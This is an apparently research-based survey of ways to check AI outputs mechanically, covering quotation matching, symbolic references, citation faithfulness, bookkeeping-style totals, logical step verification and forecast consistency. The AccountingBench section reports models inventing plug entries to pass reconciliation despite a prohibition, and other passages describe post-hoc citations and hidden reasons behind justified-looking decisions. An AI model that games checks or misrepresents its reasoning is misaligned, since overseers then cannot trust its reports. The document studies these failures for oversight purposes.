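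They tested this on open-source models of up to 32 billion parameters. One task was to join the last letters of four names, and the schema required exactly four letters. With the reasoning held fixed, masking raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B. Restrictions on the value, such as the number of letters, helped more consistently than restrictions on the format alone.

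Masking from the first token changed GPT-5.4 nano's reasoning as well as its answer, so the model's collapse does not contradict the proof. Nguyen and colleagues accept that constraints on reasoning can help or hurt performance. Forcing Qwen3.5-4B to begin with "Let's think step by step" lowered its score on one mathematics test by 6.6%. In all three studies, models generally did better when they reasoned freely before writing the formatted record. Fan did not test masking, but the proof by Nguyen and colleagues covers masking that applies only to that final record.

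### Matching quotations

A program can check a quotation against a source outside the output. The model supplies the words and names the document, and the program searches the document for them. The fact-checking system described above converts curly quotation marks and long dashes to plain ones and ignores differences in spacing. It then requires the quotation to appear as one unbroken passage of at least two words and eight characters, since a shorter one could match almost any page. The code discards quotations that fail, along with any assertion left without a quotation.

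A string search is better suited than a language model to checking whether a quotation appears on the cited page. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models detect legal citations that point to the wrong page. In 92% of the hard cases where the text quoted its source word for word and GPT-5 wrongly accepted the citation, the quoted words were not on the cited page. Models that accepted bad citations often wrote that the page "expressly states" the point.

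However, exact matching rejects some genuine quotations. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports that a search of a database about plants and animals found 90.12% of 5.4 million quotations. Of those it missed, about 246,000 came from fields that the search did not cover, and others contained punctuation that the database stored differently.

Looser matching creates the opposite risk, that of accepting a misquotation. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that judges whether research papers contain new ideas, compares quotations with their sources using the ratio 2M/T, where M is the number of matching words and T is the total number of words in both texts. It accepts a quotation if a confidence score based on the match exceeds 0.6. If a source reads "The drug does not raise the risk of stroke" and the quotation omits "not", the ratio is 2 · 8/17, or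 0.94, although the meaning is reversed. Cleaning up punctuation and then matching exactly is safer. OpenNovelty handles failed matches more soundly. If a model judges that an earlier paper refutes a claim to novelty but has no verified quotation, the system automatically withdraws the judgment.

### Pointers and references to data

A model can point to a passage by its position in the source instead of copying the words. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions Anthropic's Citations API, which returns references with character positions in the source document. Software that displays the text at those positions cannot misquote it. The model can still point to the wrong passage, and choosing an exact passage is much harder than choosing a document. In one test with a Qwen model in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026),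 citations scored 58 out of 100 for naming the right documents but only 6 for the exact passages. Matching each citation to the closest passage afterwards raised the passage score to 24 but lowered the document score to 49.

#### SymGen

The same idea works for figures in a table. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, call their version SymGen. The model receives the data as named fields and writes references in place of values. A sentence in a basketball report might read:

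```
{{home.city}} beat {{visitor.city}} by {{home.points - visitor.points}} points.
```

A program replaces each reference with the value from the table or the result of the calculation, so the model cannot mistype the number. A reader who hovers over a number sees which field it came from.

The model could still choose the wrong field, so Torroba Hennigen and colleagues checked the references in reports on 20 basketball games by hand. They found that 99.5% of GPT-4's references were right. Matching numbers in ordinary text to numbers in the table identified the right field only 46.1% of the time, because many fields contain the same number. The references therefore provide useful information that a program could not easily add later.

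They also ran a study in which 60 people looked for errors in game reports. Each person read two reports with references and two without. In the faulty reports, the researchers had replaced one reference with another whose value differed by at most 2. With references, people took 20% less time on average to decide whether a report was right, but they were no better at finding errors. They also felt 5% more confident, which is a slight concern because their accuracy had not improved.

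Having to write references made weaker models' answers worse, much as a complicated schema does. On 32 financial questions without worked examples, requiring references cut the share of acceptable answers from 94% to 66% for GPT-3.5 and from 94% to 88% for GPT-4. GPT-4's share rose to 91% when it wrote ordinary text first and added the references afterwards.

Mechanical checks do not cover the words around a reference. If the home team lost, the sentence above would still show two real cities and a correctly calculated margin, although a careful reader might notice the minus sign. If a sentence wrongly called a player's 12 points "a season high", nothing in it would reveal the error.

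#### Proof-Carrying Numbers

SymGen inserts values exactly as the table stores them, but writers often need to round. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a system that lets the model write the number itself and then checks it. It works as follows:

1. A database returns each figure as a "claim" with an identifier, an indicator, a country or other entity, a date, a value and a unit.
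2. The model writes its answer and puts each number inside a tag that gives the claim's identifier.
3. The program that displays the answer looks up the claim and compares the two numbers under a stated policy.
4. A number that passes gets a verification mark. One that fails gets a warning, and one without a tag gets no mark.

The policy might require exact equality or allow rounding to a set number of decimal places. It can also accept equivalent units, such as "5K" for 5,000, or allow a margin of error if the text includes a word such as "about".

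Solatorio demonstrates the system with the Philippines' economic growth in 2024, which is 5.69201612823412% in the database. The model wrote 5.69%, and the program displayed a warning because the policy required an exact match. A policy that allowed rounding to two decimal places would have accepted 5.69%, and one that allowed rounding to whole numbers would also have accepted 6%.

The model cannot mark a number as verified by writing a tick or the word "verified", because the display program ignores such text and does its own comparison. If the model omits a tag, the number stays unmarked. This is the safer error, but the system is useful only if models tag most of their numbers. Solatorio mentions early experiments with "reasonable recall" but gives no measurements.

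A mark shows that the number matches the claim the model named, but not that the sentence describes that claim correctly. The model could tag 5.69 correctly and still call it inflation instead of growth. In Solatorio's demonstration, the model called the 2024 figure "projected", although nothing in the data it received indicated this, and none of the policies checks that word. The system also does not yet cover sums, ratios and other figures that a model calculates from several claims.

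### Genuine quotations that do not support the claim

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well exact quotations supported models' claims. They gave fourteen models 222 medical questions and relevant sections of four clinical guidelines, and told them to attach a short, exact quotation to every clinical claim. A program checked the quotations against the guidelines, allowing for small differences in formatting and for marked omissions. Another model then judged whether the quotations alone supported everything in each claim. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human reviewers on a sample of 70 claims.

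The results for six of the models, as shares of all their claims, were:

| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotations support the whole claim | Full support after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
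| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

The first five models score almost the same on the quotation check, although GPT-5 mini fully supported more than twice as many of its claims as Claude Opus 5. Every quotation Opus 5 supplied was genuine. The most common fault was a claim that went further than its quotation. For example, Opus 5 advised telling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily "from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, but the quotation supported only the dose and the purpose, not the starting date. Less often, a model turned a weak recommendation into a strong one or applied a statement about one group of patients to everyone. Quotations very rarely contradicted the claims.

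The last column shows that most of the missing evidence was available in the guidelines. Zhang and colleagues had a model search the guideline sections again for text that would support the incomplete claims, which raised the share of Opus 5's claims with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. Its main problem was therefore quoting too little rather than inventing facts. That is reassuring about the answers, but a doctor who saw only the original quotations would still have to look something up for more than 60% of the claims. Explicitly telling the models that quotations must support every point helped most of them, but some claims still lacked full support.

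These conditions were favourable because a language model had generated each question from a passage in the guidelines, so the guidelines probably contained the answer. Onweller and colleagues tested a harder task, in which models searched the web and wrote research reports with links. For the eleven closed models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but a model judge found that the linked pages supported only 39% to 77% of the facts attributed to them. Support fell as models searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links remained as sound as before.

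The rates depend heavily on the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which 78% to 94% of citations supported their claims, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. These figures are not evidence that checking links can replace reading the pages.

### Citations attached after the answer

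A cited document can support a claim even if the model didn't get the claim from it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced what the model wrote. For example, a model that has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write this from memory and then cite whichever document mentions Berlin, which the paper calls *post-rationalisation*.

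To look for it, they had the model Command R+ answer questions from five retrieved documents. They then copied a short phrase from the answer into a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked again. The model now cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, showed that the second kind of figure means little without a control. They repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and checked how often it would have cited the altered passage anyway. For passages already cited elsewhere in the answer, the rate was 79% to 90% with the planted words and 100% without them, so the high rate came from the choice of passages, not the planted words. A stricter count, of how often the matching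 sentence itself cited the altered passage, showed an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points, though only one of the four sets of questions was large enough to measure it precisely.

Planting words in relevant passages that the model had not cited also had an effect, but one much smaller than 57%. Four planted words moved the citation in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The two studies used different models and counted differently. Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all cases and required the matching sentence to cite the altered passage.

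In one example, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead, although the article about Ledger was still available. This is good evidence that wording alone can lead a model to cite a passage, but weaker evidence about how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, because the added words also make the passage look as if it supports the answer.

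Training a model to answer correctly did not solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding right answers. Two moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

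Whether faithfulness matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. An overseer who only wants to know whether a claim is true can judge the cited passage without knowing how the model used it, just as a reader can check the certificate for a greatest common divisor without knowing who found it. Wallat and colleagues argue that faithfulness matters more in law and medicine, where readers may struggle to tell whether a complicated document supports a statement and may rely on the citation as a sign of how the model reached its answer. Choosing sources after reaching an answer also makes it easy to leave out passages that count against it, and a program that matches quotations cannot detect the omission.

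## Subtotals, balances and reasoning steps that must agree

A program needs a source outside the output to check a quotation or a database reference. An output can also contain its own redundancy, in figures or statements that must agree with each other. Bookkeepers have relied on this kind of redundancy for centuries, and their checks miss much the same errors as a program checking a model's accounts does.

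### Double-entry bookkeeping

In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction goes into two accounts, as a debit in one and an equal credit in the other. In a firm's own books, a debit to the bank account means that money has come in, and a credit means that money has gone out. Suppose a repair shop opens with €5,000 from its owner, pays the €1,840 tool invoice from the previous section, earns €600 and pays €450 in rent:

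| Transaction | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's money | Bank 5,000 | Capital 5,000 |
| Tools | Tools 1,840 | Bank 1,840 |
| Repairs | Bank 600 | Income 600 |
| Rent | Rent 450 | Bank 450 |
| Total | 7,890 | 7,890 |

If the bookkeeper records the debit for the tools correctly but writes the credit as 1,480, the credits add up to only 7,530 and the totals no longer match. The gap of 360 also hints at swapped digits, because it is divisible by nine and swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine.

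But if the bookkeeper misreads the invoice and writes 1,480 on both sides, both columns add up to 7,530 and the error goes undetected. The totals also match if the bookkeeper records the tools as rent, forgets to record the rent payment, or makes two mistakes in one column that cancel out.

The bank statement exposes some of these errors. It shows a balance of €3,310, while a ledger with 1,480 on both sides shows €3,670. It would also reveal a missing rent payment, but not a tool purchase recorded as rent, because the same amount left the bank either way.

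Someone who invents whole transactions can still make the totals match. Between 2003 and 2008, fraudsters at Satyam Computer Services created about 100 fictitious sales invoices a month. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the company reported them both as revenue and as money owed by customers, just as double entry treats a genuine sale on credit. The fraudsters also hid the invoices from business unit managers, who would have questioned whether the customers were real. *The Fabricator*, counter-fraud guidance from the Australian government, recommends reconciling two sets of records, which helps most when the same person cannot alter both.

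### Conservation laws, units and cross-totals

Scientific calculations can be checked in a similar way. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook mentions conservation of energy as a more sophisticated version of testing that a transaction's inputs equal its outputs. Such checks are often easy to write, but Cook stresses that passing them is necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer.

Suppose a model calculates the speed of a ball that has fallen 5 metres from rest. The right formula is v = √(2gh), which gives 9.9 m/s with g = 9.8 m/s². A unit check would catch the wrong formula v = gh, because it gives square metres per second squared instead of metres per second. The check would miss v = √(gh), which gives the wrong answer of 7 m/s, because the missing 2 has no units.

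A conservation-of-energy check catches this error. The falling ball loses mgh = 49 joules of potential energy, but at 7 m/s it has only ½mv² = 24.5 joules of kinetic energy. But a model that also left out the ½ would report 49 joules for each, and its figures would agree, so the checker has to calculate the energies itself rather than rely on the model's figures.

Adding up a table by two routes has the same weakness. In a printed table of sales by shop and month, the row totals and the column totals must add up to the same grand total. If a model copies the table and misreads one cell, one row and one column no longer match their printed totals, and the wrong cell is where they cross. If the model calculates the totals from its own copy instead, they agree however many cells it misread. (A later section covers checksums for computations too large to repeat.)

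### Figures the checker can recompute

These examples suggest asking a model for intermediate figures that the checker can recompute from the inputs or compare with a record the model cannot alter. A figure is nearly useless for checking if the model can adjust it to fit the answer.

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models' figures match a program's recalculation. Each task supplies an invented business's opening balances, invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents. The model writes the journal entries, cites the documents behind each one, and reports a closing balance sheet. A program then applies the entries to the opening balances and calculates the resulting balance sheet.

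DeepSeek Chat reported the right balance sheet in only 6.7% of 480 tasks, but its entries implied the right one in 47.3%. The same gap was 26 to 31 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3 235B and Gemini 3 Flash. With these models, an overseer does better to calculate totals from the entries than to rely on the reported ones.

GPT-5 had no such gap. Its reported balance sheets scored 46.5%, and those implied by its entries scored 46.3%. Grok 4.3 had a small gap, but it supplied only 40% of the expected entries, so its balance sheets were fairly consistent with an incomplete set of books. Replaying entries also does not test whether the documents support them. In a smaller set of tasks, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries whose accounts and amount it got right.

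Tumpati and colleagues then showed three of the models where their reported balance sheets differed from their entries, without revealing the correct figures, and let them revise once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. On 45 tasks where Gemini's entries were correct but its balance sheet was wrong, one revision fixed 84.4% of the balance sheets, while picking the most consistent of three fresh answers fixed 28.9%.

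The feedback made some models worse at tasks whose documents contradicted each other, where the right response was to report the contradiction and leave the accounts blank. Correct reports fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17 for Qwen. The 13-point fall for Gemini was not statistically significant. If a model has missed a contradiction, telling it that its totals disagree encourages it to make them agree instead of questioning the documents.

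### AccountingBench

Models sometimes make figures agree by falsifying the records. In 2025 Penrose, which sells accounting software and so has a commercial interest in the subject, published AccountingBench. The benchmark tested whether models could keep a real company's books month after month. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the test used one year of data from a software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Penrose compared the models' balances with those of a certified public accountant.

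Members of the Penrose team explained the design in a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage. They gave the models a ledger with eight months of past transactions as a guide, and tools for querying the data and running Python code. At the end of each month, the model had to reconcile its ledger with the bank statements and identify the transactions that accounted for any difference. The team cleared the model's context every month, but the model could look up its earlier decisions and comments.

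The strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. According to a team member's summary on frontpage, Claude 4 and Grok 4 were the models that started well. Later in the year, balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. If anything, these results overstate the models' accuracy, because Penrose charted only the best of three runs for each model.

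The models kept passing reconciliation checks while their books got worse. Some invented transactions to close a gap, and others pulled in unrelated ones. One agent wrote in its log, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference." Human bookkeepers do this too, and call it a plug entry. The prompt explicitly prohibited it. A team member reported that the prohibition reduced the behaviour at first, but that models eventually ignored it.

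The check used an outside record, a bank statement that the models could not change, but they could add entries to the ledger until its balance matched the statement. Requiring a separate bank record or invoice with the same date and amount for every entry would have made this much harder. It would still have missed some errors, such as when Claude recorded a hosting bill as a software subscription, which has no effect on the bank balance.

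Mistakes also carried over from month to month. The team describes a bank account whose opening balance in the ledger differed from the statement by more than $100,000. Models tended either to do nothing about such discrepancies or to make a first pass without removing duplicates, which left the next month's starting point worse.

Accounting is still hard for newer models, though the evidence comes from a different test. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks from ten invented companies. The data company Mercor built the test with Ramp, which sells finance software. Accountants wrote an average of 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each task. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria overall and 59.4% on reconciliation tasks.

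Few answers were entirely right. Muse Spark 1.1 completed 21.5% of tasks correctly at least once in eight attempts, the highest share of any model. No model completed more than 2.6% of tasks correctly in all eight. The judge saw the models' final answers but not their working, so the results do not show how often models forced accounts to balance.

### Checking written reasoning step by step

The steps of an argument must also agree with each other. In an example from *SymStep* (2026), a model solving a puzzle about three people's jobs and drinks correctly deduced that Adam was the engineer, then listed him as the teacher in its final answer. SymStep turns each deduction into a simple constraint, such as "Adam's job is engineer", and rejects any deduction that contradicts one already accepted.

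A chain of reasoning can be consistent and still wrong, so a stronger check tests whether each step follows from what came before. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, do this by having a language model translate each step into formal logic and passing the result to the solver z3. They illustrate it with a rule that children qualify for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The model reasons as follows:

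1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.
2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023.
3. A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies.
4. Charlie qualifies.

The question supports step 1. Step 2 needs an unstated premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. VeriCoT uses a language model to supply this premise, and z3 confirms that the step then follows. Step 3 follows from the benefit rule, since anyone 18 or younger is under 21, and step 4 follows from the other three.

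A step fails if it contradicts what came before, if no suitable premise supports it, or if the language model cannot translate it. Suppose step 2 claimed that Charlie was at most 15. Feng and colleagues call this a contradiction, but their premise sets only an upper limit of 18, which is compatible with the claim, so the solver would classify it as unsupported rather than false.

They tested VeriCoT on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The last column below follows from their other figures.

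| Questions | Chains in which every step passed | Right answers among these | Right answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |

A pass was good evidence that an answer was right on the logic puzzles, which state all the rules needed to solve them. It was very weak evidence on the biomedical questions, because answers that failed were right almost as often as answers that passed. Most chains failed on all three sets, including many that led to right answers.

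A chain can pass only if every step translates into logic, so the share of fully translatable chains is at least as high as the pass rate. The most common failure was a step without enough support. When Feng and colleagues showed the model its errors and let it revise, the pass rates rose to 60.1% for the puzzles, 25.2% for tax law and 33.4% for biomedicine. The share of translation failures hardly changed. Among the puzzle chains that passed, the share with right answers fell from 94.1% to 90.1%.

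#### Convenient premises

An unstated premise can make an argument appear valid, much as a plug entry makes a ledger balance, because any step follows from a convenient enough assumption. VeriCoT therefore lists the premises it has added for a person to read, and can have a model judge review them. The judge accepted 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises and 87% to 96% of those attributed to the source text, depending on the question set. The solver establishes only that the formal steps follow from the formal premises. Language models still do the translation and supply the premises, so the check depends on trusting them.

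A step can also pass without contributing anything, for instance by restating an earlier one. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) deals with this in training by rewarding steps that are both valid and new.

#### Checking while the model writes

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each reasoning step before the model writes the next. If a step scores too low, the model receives a short description of the failure and rewrites its reasoning from that point. A step scores lower if one of its premises comes from the claim to be decided, which prevents the model from assuming its answer.

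They tested seven models on eight sets of questions. LogicTrack usually reduced the share of steps that failed the solver's check, but its effect on answers was less consistent, as these examples show:

| Model and questions | Failed steps, before → after | Right answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, tax law | 32.6% → 10.8% | 60.3% → 73.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, LogiQA | 46.3% → 16.1% | 61.9% → 54.6% |
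| Gemini 2.5, FOLIO | 75.6% → 27.8% | 79.3% → 77.6% |
| Gemini 2.5, SemEval | 63.8% → 74.0% | 93.7% → 93.7% |
| GPT-5 nano, ProofWriter | 24.6% → 21.5% | 100% → 99.5% |

On LogiQA, GPT-4o mini wrote far more passing steps but gave fewer right answers. GPT-5 nano originally solved every ProofWriter puzzle even though about a quarter of its steps failed. A failed step is therefore weak evidence that the answer is wrong. The step may have left something out, or the translation may have been faulty.

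#### Typed proof sketches

Translation is less of a problem if the model writes in a checkable form from the start. In *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026), the model outlines a proof in a small formal language. Each step states its goal, the facts it uses, and its type, such as a case split or a proof by contradiction.

A small trusted kernel expands each step into statements that need proof. For a case split on a condition c, it requires one proof of the goal assuming c and another assuming c is false. The kernel proves what it can and sends the rest to outside solvers, which must return certificates. If one step fails, the model edits only that step, and the kernel reuses its results for the others.

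ProofSketcher proved 92.2% of the olympiad-level problems in miniF2F, compared with 88.9% for the specialised model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. It proved 58.3% of the theorems in LeanDojo, which come from Lean's mathematical library, and 44.6% in ProofNet. All these problems start with a formal statement, so the results don't measure how much everyday reasoning a model could write this way. Kommuru and colleagues warn that translating from the kernel's language to the solver's is a common source of subtle errors.

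### Whether the written steps are the ones the model used

The steps that a checker accepts may not be the ones that led the model to its answer. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), a model first reasons freely in a separate block, then writes a series of records, one per step. Each record contains one new conclusion, the rule used to reach it and the earlier steps it depends on. A successful check shows that the records form a valid argument, but not that they match the earlier reasoning. The paper nevertheless describes this design as enforcing faithful reasoning and making the model's decision process transparent.

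As with citations, the difference matters most when the overseer wants to know why a model made a decision, not just whether its conclusion is true. Suppose a bank may, but need not, refuse applicants with less than a year in their current job. A model could reject such an applicant because of their postcode and then write a flawless argument from the employment rule. Every step would pass the check, and the overseer would not learn that the model approves similar applicants from other areas.

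LogicTrack ties the written steps more closely to the answer, because the model must continue from steps the checker has accepted. The model may still have settled on an answer before writing them. Hu and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) on explanations that misrepresent how a model reached its answer, but do not test for this. One test would be to alter an accepted step and see whether the answer changes, as the citation studies in the previous section altered documents to see whether the citations changed.

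## Separate answers that must be consistent

An overseer who can't verify an AI's answer directly can still ask it several related questions and test whether the answers are compatible. Nobody can recompute the chance that a candidate will win an election the way a program can recompute a balance sheet, and few people can tell whether a chess engine far stronger than any human has judged a position correctly. But the probabilities that a bill will pass this year and that it won't must add up to 100%. A chess position must get the same evaluation if the two sides swap places, and a court case must get the same verdict if someone rewords the facts.

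Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give such rules a general form in which, if a set of questions satisfies some relation P, the correct answers must satisfy some relation Q. A person must be able to check both relations, but doesn't need to know any of the correct answers. If a model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, though the violation doesn't show which. The check is complete, because correct answers always pass, but it isn't sound, because wrong answers can satisfy Q too.

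The overseer should ask each question in a separate conversation. A model that sees both questions can choose its second answer to fit the first, much as models in AccountingBench added entries to make a ledger match the bank statement.

### A sure profit from inconsistent forecasts

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) imagine a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so the second probability can't be higher than the first.

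Suppose the forecaster will buy or sell tickets that pay €100 if an event happens, at prices that match these probabilities. A trader buys the 1% ticket for €40 and sells the 5% ticket for €50, which leaves €10 in hand. The final profit depends on the result:

| Result | Trader receives | Trader pays out | Profit, including the first €10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate loses or wins by less than 1% | €0 | €0 | €10 |
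| Candidate wins by 1% to 5% | €100 | €0 | €110 |
| Candidate wins by 5% or more | €100 | €100 | €10 |

The trader makes at least €10 without knowing anything about the election. More generally, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of forecasts allows a sure profit exactly when no probability distribution could produce those forecasts, as *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains. A checker that looks for the best guaranteed bet will therefore find any violation of the probability rules, however many forecasts it involves.

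If pᵢ is the forecast for event i and bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against), the trader's profit is

Σ bᵢ(1ᵢ − pᵢ),

where 1ᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Andrews measures inconsistency by the largest profit that a trader can guarantee when the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1. In the election example this is 0.05, with half the stake on each event. The calculation needs only the forecasts and the logical relations between the events, so nobody has to wait for the election.

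### Chess engines

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. It evaluates a position on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. They used four rules:

- **Mirroring.** Giving White's setup to Black and Black's to White doesn't change the evaluation for the player to move.
- **Rotation and reflection.** Without pawns or castling, turning or flipping the board makes no difference.
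- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it doesn't change the expected result.
- **Recommended move.** The evaluation stays about the same after the engine's own choice of best move.

The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Rule | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
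| Rotation and reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The rates for rotation and reflection are high partly because they are based on the largest difference among several versions of each board. Large differences were rare under every rule, but some mattered. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could force a quick win.

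Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before each evaluation reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that looked for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling. A low failure rate on random positions is therefore weak evidence about positions an opponent chooses. Stockfish, another superhuman engine, also sometimes broke each of the rules.

The same study found inconsistent legal judgments. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused a suspect bail but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. A smaller model, trained to detect human rights violations, reversed half of its "no violation" verdicts when the researchers reworded the fact it gave the most weight.

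### Forecasts by language models

Language models were much less consistent than chess engines. Fluri and colleagues counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 had strong violations in 10.9% of pairs of an event and its negation, and in 58.8% of tests of Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A. In a test with paraphrased questions, random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations.

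Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the approach to ten rules. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by exploiting it, in a market that penalized errors more heavily near 0% and 100%. For example, forecasts for an event and its negation should add up to 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% miss that total by ten points, and so do forecasts of 89% and 1%, but the second pair scores more than five times as badly. A forecaster failed a test if its violation was at least as bad as the first pair's.

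They also compared each forecaster's consistency with its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table shows six of the rules, where F is the forecast probability. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

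| Rule | Failures by o1-mini, market questions | Correlation with Brier score, market questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(A) + F(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| F(A) = F(A reworded) | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| F(A) ≤ F(B) if A implies B | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| F(A and B) lies between F(A) + F(B) − 1 (or 0, if higher) and the lower of F(A) and F(B) | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
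| F(A) · F(B given A) = F(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| F(A) = F(A given B) · F(B) + F(A given not B) · (1 − F(B)) | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

Across all ten rules, the correlation with Brier scores was 0.62 for questions from prediction websites and 0.49 for questions that a model generated from news articles. This is only moderate evidence that consistency can be a proxy for accuracy, because Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same scores, not much lower than those for consistency. The rule for conditional probabilities had a much higher correlation, but picking the best of ten rules after seeing the results exaggerates how well it will do in future tests.

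Newer models follow some of the simplest rules. When asked in English in *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. But they got the order wrong in 29% to 33% of tests where the probability should only rise or only fall as some quantity increases.

Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, with web search, to forecast events and their negations separately. Each pair of probabilities should total 100%, but the totals were typically off by about 22 percentage points (a mean squared error of 0.047). Stronger models released since these tests may do better.

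### Adjusting forecasts to be consistent

Paleka and colleagues tested whether making GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent would also make them more accurate. Their program asked the model related questions, then replaced its answers with probabilities that satisfied a chosen consistency rule. Of the sets of probabilities that did so, it used the one that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit against the model's original answers. The new forecasts followed the chosen rule better, but they were not reliably more accurate or more consistent under other rules.

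In the election example, the inconsistency shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one. The closest consistent pair to 40% and 50% is 45% and 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this change improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it worse.

Yuan and colleagues looked for such a reason in the model's written reasoning. For each of 1,587 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 generated related questions, and GPT-5.1 answered all of them separately. They then trained a small Qwen model to read the forecasts and the reasoning behind them and to produce a revised set. They compared it with simpler methods:

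| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Change in violations of rules about totals |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask an untrained model to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten runs of GPT-5.1 on each question | −6.6% | −41.5% |
| Use the trained model | −9.3% | −86.1% |

The two methods that removed every violation produced the least accurate forecasts, one of them less accurate than the originals. When the researchers withheld the reasoning from the trained model, its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from combining the evidence behind different forecasts, and the consistency checks helped by showing where to re-examine that evidence.

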